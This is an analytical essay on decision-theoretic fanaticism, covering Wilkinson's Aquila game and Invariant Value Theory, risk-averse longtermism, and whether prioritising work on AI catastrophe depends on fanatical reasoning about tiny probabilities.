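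Wilkinson begins with a time t, perhaps a thousand years from now and perhaps a billion, beyond which we can make no specific predictions. Any surviving descendants may live in many clusters, around different stars or galaxies. The accelerating expansion of the universe will eventually carry these clusters too far apart to affect one another, so a disaster can then destroy one cluster but not all of them. He assumes that each cluster has some chance of founding another and some chance of dying out, independently of the rest, and that the first chance is at least as great as the second. The value of the future is then roughly the clusters' combined lifespan in years, multiplied by the average value of a year in one cluster. For simplicity, he first supposes that this average is equally likely to be some positive amount or its negative.

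The exact distribution is complicated, so Wilkinson replaces it with a simpler one that behaves in the same way, which he calls the Aquila game. The probability density of a total value v is

a / (b + |v|^(3/2)),

where a and b are positive constants. Every outcome is finite, and the curve is symmetric about 0.

To find the expected value, we multiply each v by its density and add up the results. For large v, the density is close to a/v^(3/2), so the product is close to a/√v. The sum from 0 to a large X is about 2a√X, which grows without limit as X does. The positive half therefore contributes plus infinity and the negative half minus infinity, so their sum is undefined. The halves cancel if we stop at the same distance on both sides, but if we add from −X to 4X, the total is about 2a√X, which again grows without limit.

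The problem remains even if we think the model is probably wrong. With a credence of 10⁻³⁰ in the Aquila game, the positive half still contributes 10⁻³⁰ times infinity, which is infinity, and the negative half contributes negative infinity. No finite value elsewhere in the calculation changes this. Every option we ever face then has an undefined expected value, including saving a child and doing nothing.

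Wilkinson uses this feature to answer doubts about the model. Perhaps civilisation can't keep growing, or perhaps some exotic physical event could kill every cluster at once. He replies that we don't know that either is true, so we should give some credence to their being false, and any credence is enough. I find this reply less secure than it looks. When Wilkinson discusses a simpler argument, that someone might one day play a game with no expected value, he allows that we may have to take every possible outcome seriously without taking every possible probability distribution seriously. The Aquila game is also a distribution, so we may not have to take it seriously either, though it has some support from cosmology.

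The model is also more sensitive to its assumptions than the phrase "at least as great" suggests. By standard results about processes of this kind, the power 3/2 arises only if clusters are founded and die out at exactly the same rate. If they die out faster by, say, one in a million per year, a single cluster leads to a million cluster-years on average, and the expectation is finite. If they are founded faster, the process has a positive chance of never ending, in which case the total is infinite. But this probably doesn't solve the problem for expected value theory, because someone whose uncertainty about the two rates is spread smoothly across the point where they are equal still gets an infinite average on each side.

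Wilkinson sets infinite value aside. If the universe contains infinitely many happy lives whatever we do, the total is the same for every option, so simple totalism again gives no ranking. He thinks this problem can be solved and refers to *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, a chapter he wrote with Tarsney for the 2025 volume. One natural approach is to compare only the parts of the universe that our choice changes. If those parts are finite, the usual case for longtermism still works. It is much less clear what to do when a choice might change an infinite amount, as in Dyson's Wager. Wilkinson also says that solving the problem of infinite value would not make the Aquila game any less troublesome.

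### Cutting off both ends

One solution is to give up risk neutrality. If utility grows slowly enough as value rises, and falls slowly enough as value drops, the extreme outcomes no longer dominate the sum. Taking square roots isn't quite enough for the Aquila game, but any lower power works, such as the fourth root. Wilkinson resists this solution. He suggests it would be odd to settle the right attitude to risk by asking which one makes our actual options easy to compare, when we could consider simple cases where our intuitions are clear.

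Wilkinson prefers to extend expected value theory to cover the difficult cases while keeping all its existing verdicts. Some existing extensions, such as Relative Expectation Theory, still leave some of these cases uncovered. Relative Expectation Theory compares two options percentile by percentile and adds up the differences. It implies that saving a child is better than doing nothing, because the outcome is one life better at every percentile. But it can't compare two options that give humanity different chances of survival, and those are the cases longtermists care about most.

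Wilkinson's own proposal, Invariant Value Theory, works as follows.

1. Arrange an option's possible outcomes from worst to best, by percentile.
2. Cut off the worst outcomes, with total probability ε, and the best outcomes, with the same total probability.
3. Add up what remains, weighted by probability. This sum is finite.
4. Let ε shrink towards 0. If the sum approaches a limit, that limit is the option's value.

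In the symmetric Aquila game, the two sides cancel at every ε, so the game is worth 0. If the game also saves one life whatever happens, it is worth 1. When good and bad futures aren't equally likely, the sums don't approach a limit. Wilkinson then matches two options' outcomes by percentile and applies the same cuts to the difference between them. The first option is better if its value minus the second's ends up positive.

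### Any chance of survival against any number of present lives

Wilkinson infers from this that if the future is more likely to be good than bad, then any increase in the probability that humanity survives, however slight, is better than any finite benefit to people alive today, however large. The same holds for any increase in the probability that the future is good, given that humanity survives.

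A short calculation, not in Wilkinson's paper, shows where this comes from. Suppose humanity survives with probability p and then faces a skewed Aquila game, whose constant a is a₁ on the good side and a₂ on the bad side. If humanity doesn't survive, the value is 0.

- The chance of a total above some large v is about 2pa₁/√v.
- So the total that has only a chance q of being exceeded is about 4p²a₁²/q². On the bad side, the matching figure is −4p²a₂²/q².
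- Adding these up from the cuts inwards gives about 4p²(a₁² − a₂²)/ε, plus an amount that stays finite as ε shrinks.

When a₁ is greater than a₂, a rise in p increases the first term by a fixed quantity divided by ε. A benefit to present people adds only a fixed number of lives, so the gain from the rise in p exceeds it once ε is small enough.

Suppose b is 1, value is counted in lives, and the future has a 60 per cent chance of being good if there is one. Raising p from 0.5 by one in a billion gains about 1.4 lives when ε is 10⁻¹⁰, about 137,000 when ε is 10⁻¹⁵, and about 14 billion, more than everyone now alive, when ε is 10⁻²⁰. So the interests of the present generation are outweighed only because of outcomes with probabilities around 10⁻²⁰ and below. Someone who denies Fanaticism because they ignore such probabilities will stop lowering ε long before it reaches 10⁻²⁰, and Invariant Value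 Theory gives them no reason to continue.

Under the same formula, the result depends on whether the future is good. If a₂ is greater than a₁, the sign flips, and raising the chance of survival is worse than any finite loss to present people. If the two are equal, raising the chance of survival adds no value, and the choice depends on the benefits to present people. Wilkinson expects the skew to be positive, because future people will more likely try to make their descendants happy than miserable, and will have better technology for doing so. But he grants that a pessimist may reasonably disagree, and for a pessimist the theory makes reducing the risk of extinction in effect infinitely bad.

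Making the future better is safer in this respect, since it helps whether the future is more likely to be good or bad. It can also matter more. Let g be the chance that a surviving civilisation has a good future. For a given b, the formula makes options better or worse in proportion to p²(2g − 1). Starting from p = 0.5 and g = 0.6, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point increases this score by 4 per cent, while raising g by one percentage point increases it by 10 per cent. A policy that raised the chance of survival by one point but lowered g by one point would therefore be a mistake, by an unlimited margin.

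In practice, almost anything we do, including saving a child from malaria, might shift p or g a little. If saving the child does shift either one, then on this theory the child's own life is only a tie-breaker, and what matters is the direction of the shift. We can't work out that direction from this theory or from Fanaticism.

Wilkinson calls his result "only suggestive". The true model of the future may have an ordinary expected value. He thinks it more plausible that the models we should take seriously together give a distribution so badly behaved that even Invariant Value Theory can't rank our options. In either case, the implication would not apply in practice.

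The theory also violates Independence, the principle that mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, never changes their ranking. For example, one life for certain is better than the symmetric Aquila game, which is worth 0. Suppose we flip a coin and, on heads, replace whichever option we have with the skewed game in which g is 0.6. The mixture with the certain life has p = 0.5 and g = 0.6, so it scores 0.05 on the measure above. The mixture with the symmetric game has p = 1 and g = 0.55, so it scores 0.1, which makes it better by more than any number of lives. Wilkinson answers that no theory can satisfy Independence here without violating some other very plausible condition.

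He also considers the objection that making the two cuts equal is arbitrary. He replies that only equal cuts give every symmetric gamble the value at its centre. That is a good reason, but a lot depends on it. If we cut ε from the top and half as much from the bottom, the bad side counts double, and survival is better than extinction only if g is above about 59 per cent. So if the future has a 55 per cent chance of being good, preventing extinction is infinitely good or infinitely bad depending on which cuts we use.

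### Longtermism for the cautious

A longtermist who isn't risk neutral may reach a very different conclusion. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) keeps the total view of value but changes the rule for choosing under uncertainty to Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, which lets a cautious person give more weight to the worst outcomes and less to the best.

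His model has four possible futures:

| Future | Value (happy life-years) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or short and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99 in 100 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can give to the Happy Future Fund, which lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, or to the Quiet End Foundation, which painlessly raises it by the same amount. The other futures become proportionally more or less likely. The happy future adds 10¹⁴ to the expected value and the miserable one subtracts only 10¹², so by this measure the Happy Future Fund is much better.

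Now suppose the donor is cautious enough to prefer about 35 sightings of new birds for certain to an even chance of 100 or none. Buchak's theory represents this caution by raising the probability of getting at least a given value to the power 1.5. The long happy future then gets a weight of about 3 in 100 million instead of 1 in 100,000, and contributes about 3 × 10¹¹. The miserable future gets a weight of about 1.5 in 10 million and subtracts 1.5 × 10¹². Making both futures more likely is now worse overall, so the donor should choose the Quiet End Foundation, even though a happy future is a hundred times more likely than a miserable one. Under Invariant Value Theory, odds of 51 to 49 in favor of a happy future would be enough to put survival ahead of any finite present good.

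Pettigrew then argues that even donors who don't mind risk may have to choose in this way. It seems that a climber leading a roped party should give extra weight to the caution of members who are much more cautious than the others, because a fall would injure everyone. Our choices about extinction likewise affect a great many people, most of whom are averse to risk.

He doesn't conclude that we should hasten extinction. Many readers will take the result to refute the longtermist's theory of value, or consequentialism, but he stays neutral on this. The result is less stable when he lets both charities also shift the odds towards better futures. A small shift is then enough for the mildly cautious donor to prefer the Happy Future Fund, though a more cautious donor needs a much larger one.

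Wilkinson would reject the decision theory, since his arguments for Fanaticism lead to near-total risk neutrality. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, instead object to an argument like the one about the climbers. They doubt that we must consider other people's attitudes to risk at all, especially those of future people, since our choices determine who will exist. This objection does not affect Pettigrew's first argument, in which the donor relies only on their own caution.

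## Does prioritising AI catastrophe depend on fanaticism?

Wilkinson has published almost nothing about AI. The one exception is a 2019 policy submission to the Australian Human Rights Commission on the governance of AI in Australia, which he lists on his CV. In April 2025 the online archive PhilArchive listed seventeen works by him, on subjects such as infinite value, risk aversion, carbon offsetting and the ethics of markets, but none on AI. On his website he gives his fields as normative ethics and decision theory, with side interests in applied ethics and the philosophy of physics and time.

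Wilkinson also discusses AI in his forum comments, where he posts as HaydenW. David Kinney's post *Longtermism and Computational Complexity* argues that working out which long-term risks to prevent may take more computation than finite agents can manage. Wilkinson replied that people can easily find out their own credence in an AI catastrophe by asking themselves how confident they are, but that it is hard to check whether this credence is consistent with everything else they believe. Kinney had also remarked that nobody needs longtermism to justify action on climate change, which is already doing harm. Wilkinson thought this was no objection to longtermism itself, but "potentially a great objection to working on AI risk". He added that most longtermist effective altruists would reject fanaticism, although he thinks there are good arguments for it.

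These passing remarks don't amount to a position on AI, so anyone who cites Wilkinson for or against AI safety work is drawing their own inference.

### Three small probabilities

People who call concern about AI a Pascal's mugging may be thinking of any of three probabilities:

- the probability that AI causes a catastrophe;
- the probability that a given person or programme averts it;
- the probability that the future will be vast if humanity survives.

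The essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, on the blog Thing of Things, is about the first. Its author asked people who work in AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade. They gave answers like 10, 20 or 50 per cent, and sometimes 99, but nobody said one in a sextillion (10²¹). The author's own estimate is about 1 per cent, which is still an ordinary probability, close to the share of Americans in prison or jail.

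These were informal conversations, and the essay acknowledges that people who expect imminent extinction are the ones who take jobs trying to prevent it. The answers are therefore weak evidence about the risk, but better evidence about how people in the field reason. Most of them don't think they are betting on a remote possibility.

A commenter who works in AI safety replied to the essay with a better version of the charge, writing that even if the risk is large, the amount by which a typical person can change it is "vanishingly small". Other critics focus on the third probability. They grant that extinction may be likely, but find the argument fanatical because it relies on a small chance of astronomically many future people. Pointing to a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe does not answer this objection. Bostrom, for example, argues that if we give his estimate of humanity's potential even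 a 1 per cent chance of being correct, then cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives.

### One programme, 10,000 contributors

Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that a safety programme would remove one hundredth of this risk. The programme then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of averting the catastrophe. If 10,000 people contribute equally, each of them accounts for a chance of 5 × 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 20 million. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, the programme saves 4 million lives in expectation, or 400 per contributor.

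Preferring the contribution to saving one life for certain does not require Fanaticism. The stakes are fixed at 8 billion lives, which a fanatic may find too small. For example, a fanatic who ranks gambles by the expected square root of the number of lives saved gives the contribution a score of about 0.0045 and saving one life for certain a score of 1. This fanatic would contribute only if more than 4 × 10¹⁴ lives were at stake. Conversely, someone who denies Fanaticism can be risk neutral about every probability above one in a billion, and will then prefer the contribution, which saves 400 lives in expectation.

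Even 400 expected lives may not be enough to make AI the priority. At Greaves and MacAskill's figure of $4,000 per life, saving 400 lives with bednets costs $1.6 million, or $40,000 a year for forty years. A contributor who could earn and donate that much would save as many expected lives by buying bednets, and would be far more likely to save somebody. If we count only people now alive, the choice depends on ordinary questions about how large the risk is, how much the programme reduces it and what else the contributor could do.

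If each contributor's chance is only 10⁻¹⁵, the expected number of lives saved among the 8 billion people alive today is 0.000008. Even a risk-neutral contributor would need at least 10¹⁵ lives at stake to match saving one life for certain, so the argument has to count future generations and give full weight to a one-in-a-quadrillion chance. At these odds, it matters whether Fanaticism is true. If it is false because probabilities this small don't count, the argument fails however large the future is. If it is true, some number of lives is large enough to make the tiny chance better than saving one life for certain, but Fanaticism doesn't imply that 10¹⁵ is enough.

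Ignoring small probabilities also causes a problem with the original numbers. Suppose the cutoff is one in a million. The programme's 1 in 2,000 chance is above the cutoff, but each contributor's 1 in 20 million chance is below it. Under this rule, the programme is worthwhile, yet each of the 10,000 contributors should treat joining it as achieving nothing. If they all follow the rule and each save one life instead, they save 10,000 lives and give up an expected 4 million.

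We could apply the cutoff to the whole group's work, but then we need to know which group. A contributor belongs to a small team, to the programme and to the group of everyone who has ever worked on AI safety. We could also divide the contributor's career into 10,000 working days, each with a chance of 5 × 10⁻¹². Expected value theory avoids this difficulty because the total expected value is the same however we divide the work.

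### Voters and airline pilots

Wiblin, in *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*, defends people who devote their lives to reducing existential risk. Nobody objects to voting or campaigning on the grounds that one person is very unlikely to change the result. He argues that work on existential risk has a better chance of success and a larger payoff than voting or campaigning.

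On a common estimate, the chance of casting the deciding vote among n voters is between 1/n and 10/n, depending on how close the race is. In an electorate of 20 million, the lower figure is 1 in 20 million, exactly our contributor's chance. But the contributor spends decades on a career, far more than the hour it takes to vote. Election odds are also based on polls and a long record of past elections, whereas our example stipulated the 5 per cent and the one hundredth. Real estimates of such quantities could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. That is a reason to doubt the estimate, but we would have just as much reason to doubt an unsupported estimate of 30 per cent.

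A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and a fatal crash caused by engine failure is much rarer still. Airlines nevertheless design for it, and pilots rehearse it in simulators although most will never face it. We consider them prudent, but airlines make millions of flights a year, so a precaution that helps one flight in a million will almost certainly save somebody before long. Humanity can go extinct only once, so the AI contributor can't rely on the long run in this way. Tracking asteroids is a closer match, because it also guards against a single, very unlikely disaster, and few people consider it foolish.

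### The mugger in the pub

Balfour's dialogue *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* shows how the same reasoning can go wrong. A descendant of Pascal, who also maximises expected utility, is drinking in a pub when a stranger tells him that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity. The stranger says that the brewery that makes Pascal's beer is also developing the only vaccine but is £2 short on its electricity bill, so Pascal can save humanity by buying him a pint.

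Pascal gives the plague a credence of one in a billion. He gives the story about the brewery, supposing the plague is real, a credence of one in a million. Together these make 10⁻¹⁵. From research on existential risk he accepts that the Earth could support a billion people for another billion years, or about 10¹⁶ lives, so the pint saves 10 lives in expectation. He then objects that humanity has a 99 per cent chance of dying out before the billion years are up. The mugger cuts the figure to a tenth of a life, and Pascal pays. (The mugger calls this two hundred days, but at his own 20,000 days to a life it should be 2,000.)

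The mugger's argument, unlike the contributor's, depends on counting people in the distant future. If we count only people now alive, the pint is worth 0.000008 lives, and £2 spent on bednets would save dozens of times as many. The mugger's probability is also 50 million times smaller than the contributor's.

But the mugger's second argument is harder to escape. He tells Pascal that every action carries some risk of destroying humanity. Driving to one grocery shop, for example, might lead to a collision with an envoy about to conclude a peace treaty. Pascal replies that going to the other shop is risky too, because its bright orange packaging might put some future leader in a rash mood, and he proposes to treat the two risks as equal. The mugger answers that they are very unlikely to be exactly equal, and that even the smallest difference decides where an expected utility maximiser should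 shop.

AI safety work could also backfire, for instance by making powerful systems easier to build, so the contributor's 5 × 10⁻⁸ must be net of the chance of making things worse. Researchers can at least look for evidence that a programme with a 1 in 2,000 chance of success does more good than harm, but nobody can do this for Pascal's choice of shop. HaydenW says that a good agent should do the research and consider how their actions might backfire before acting as Fanaticism recommends, but the mugger gives Pascal no time to do either.

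### A high risk makes the future shorter

People who put the risk at 10 or 20 per cent can answer the first version of the fanaticism charge, but their answer weakens the appeal to a vast future. The philosopher David Thorstad analyses this conflict in *High risk, low reward*, starting with a simple model from Toby Ord. In the model, every century that humanity survives has the same value v, every century carries the same extinction risk r, and nothing has value after extinction.

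1. Humanity survives the next i centuries with probability (1 − r)^i. The expected value of the future is therefore v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + …], which equals v(1 − r)/r.
2. If humanity gets through this century, it gains v and then faces the same future again. Getting through is therefore worth v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r.
3. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f lowers it from r to (1 − f)r, which raises the chance of getting through by fr.
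4. The gain is fr × v/r = fv.

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given proportion does not depend on how high the risk is. Halving a 20 per cent risk is worth half a century of human life, and so is halving a 2 per cent risk. Removing this century's risk entirely gains only one century's worth of value. If we measure the reduction in percentage points instead, it is worth less the higher the risk is, so the same reduction is worth a hundred times less when the risk is 20 per cent than when it is 0.2 per cent.

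To apply this model to the earlier example, suppose that the 5 per cent is the whole risk, that it recurs every century, and that a century contains 10 billion lives. The programme then gains 100 million lives, or 10,000 per contributor. This is 25 times the gain when we count only people now alive, which considerably strengthens the case for AI safety. But it is tiny compared with the 5 × 10¹⁶ lives each contributor would gain if 10²⁴ future people were at stake.

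Thorstad tries several ways of making the gain larger. If the value of each century grows in proportion to its number, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth is worth half of the present century. If value grows with the square of the number, the same cut is worth 4.5 present centuries. If value doesn't grow, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century is worth only five-ninths of a century.

What can make a much larger difference is a fall in the risk later on. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, on which humanity faces a few dangerous centuries and is then fairly safe. In the simplest case the danger ends with this century. Step 2 then uses the later risk instead of the present one, and a contributor with a chance of 5 × 10⁻⁸ gains the following:

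| Risk in each later century | Value of getting through this century | Lives gained per contributor |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 5 centuries | 2,500 |
| 5 per cent | 20 centuries | 10,000 |
| 0.1 per cent | 1,000 centuries | 500,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million centuries | 500 million |

The length of the dangerous period matters as well. If the risk is 20 per cent per century for five centuries, people who survive the first century have a 41 per cent chance of surviving the other four. If the danger lasts for fifty centuries, they have about a 1 in 56,000 chance of reaching safety. Thorstad argues that the time of perils hypothesis is poorly supported.

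A longtermist may answer that the hypothesis doesn't have to be likely. If we give the last row of the table a credence of 1 per cent, it adds 5 million expected lives per contributor, far more than any other row. Thorstad discusses this kind of reply in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), on his blog Reflective Altruism, and calls it "the nontrivial probability gambit". He objects that a strong and initially implausible claim needs substantial evidence to justify a credence as high as 1 per cent.

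The dispute is about evidence, but its outcome affects how much Fanaticism matters. At a credence of 1 per cent, the vast future is not a Pascalian possibility, though the contributor's chance of securing it falls to 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. At a credence of one in a billion, that chance is 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, and the last row adds only half a life. The longtermist would need an even larger future for it to dominate again, and would then rely on the kind of gamble that opponents of Fanaticism reject.

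### Gambles that opponents of Fanaticism must accept

Someone who denies Fanaticism may still have to take the contributor's gamble, because enough background uncertainty makes it stochastically dominant. Wilkinson reports that Tarsney thinks our uncertainty is wide enough to make many gambles dominant at probabilities down to at least 1 in 10⁹. The contributor's chance is fifty times that.

Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) shows that stochastic dominance can favour some ordinary gambles even when an agent has little uncertainty about the value of what they can't affect. Suppose an agent is 95 per cent sure that this value lies within 500 lives of some central figure. They are offered a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of killing one person and a probability p of saving two. Expected value theory favours the gamble when p is above 0.25. Given this background uncertainty, stochastic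 dominance alone favours it when p is above about 0.2523.

Tarsney uses a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked curve whose tails shrink exponentially. We can use the same kind of curve to work out what the AI contributor needs, though Tarsney doesn't do this. As with the Cauchy distribution in the Egyptology argument, the scale of the curve has to be about v/ε. If v is one life and ε is a chance of 5 × 10⁻⁸, the scale is 20 million lives, which corresponds to being 95 per cent sure of the background value to within 60 million lives. Few people could honestly claim to know the total value of the world's history that precisely. If the chance is 10⁻¹⁵, the scale has to be 10¹⁵ lives, and so much uncertainty would probably have to come from other inhabited planets.

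Tarsney proves that for any fixed background, a gamble eventually stops being dominant if we keep shrinking its probability and raising its prize in proportion. The probability at which this happens depends on how wide the background is and how much the agent gives up, so 1 in 10⁹ is not a general boundary below which probabilities stop counting. If the contributor could otherwise save 100 lives for certain, the background's scale has to be 2 billion lives instead of 20 million for the gamble to be dominant.

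The argument also depends on the agent caring about the total value of the world. An agent who cares only about the difference they make can ignore the background, and then stochastic dominance doesn't favour the gamble. But that view gives up the impartial concern with outcomes that led many people to worry about extinction.

### Would a fanatic choose something stranger?

If a fanatic's credence in a mugger's promise stays fixed as the promise grows, the fanatic must rank a large enough promise above research that can save only a limited number of lives. Likewise, a fanatic who values AI safety work only for the limited number of lives it could save must prefer a project that is much less likely to succeed but has a large enough payoff, if one is available. The positronium research in Dyson's Wager, with infinitely many lives at stake, looks like such a project.

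A fanatic can reasonably reply that humanity must survive to do research on positronium. Suppose a donation to that research has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of success, while a contribution to AI safety has a 5 × 10⁻⁸ chance of averting extinction. If the survivors would have more than a 2 × 10⁻⁹³ chance of creating the infinitely many lives without the donation, then the contribution to AI safety offers a better chance of creating them. Wilkinson's case excludes this possibility by stipulating that the lives depend on the donation, but real donors have no assurance of that.

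This defence changes the reason for working on AI safety. The 8 billion people now alive become a tie-breaker, and the fanatic must choose between AI projects by their effect on the most extravagant futures she gives any credence to. That might mean building powerful AI sooner, if it is more likely to make positronium work. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* mentions that human extinction might allow ecstatically happy and virtuous crabs to evolve. The example is a joke, but someone who counts chances of one in a sextillion can't dismiss the crabs merely because they are improbable. And if the value of the future resembles Wilkinson's Aquila game, expected value theory doesn't rank AI safety, positronium research or anything else above doing nothing.

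The essay also warns of the optimiser's curse, which is that the option that looks best tends to be one we have overestimated. Suppose a thousand projects would each really save one life, and our estimates are off by up to a factor of 1,000 in either direction, spread evenly over orders of magnitude. The best-looking project will then seem to save nearly 1,000 lives. This error tends to be larger when we have less evidence, so a careful fanatic should mark down positronium research much more heavily than AI safety. When the prizes are finite, this may be enough to put AI safety first. It isn't enough when the prize is infinite, because Fanaticism and stochastic dominance favour positronium research over any finite good as long as the probability of the prize is above zero.
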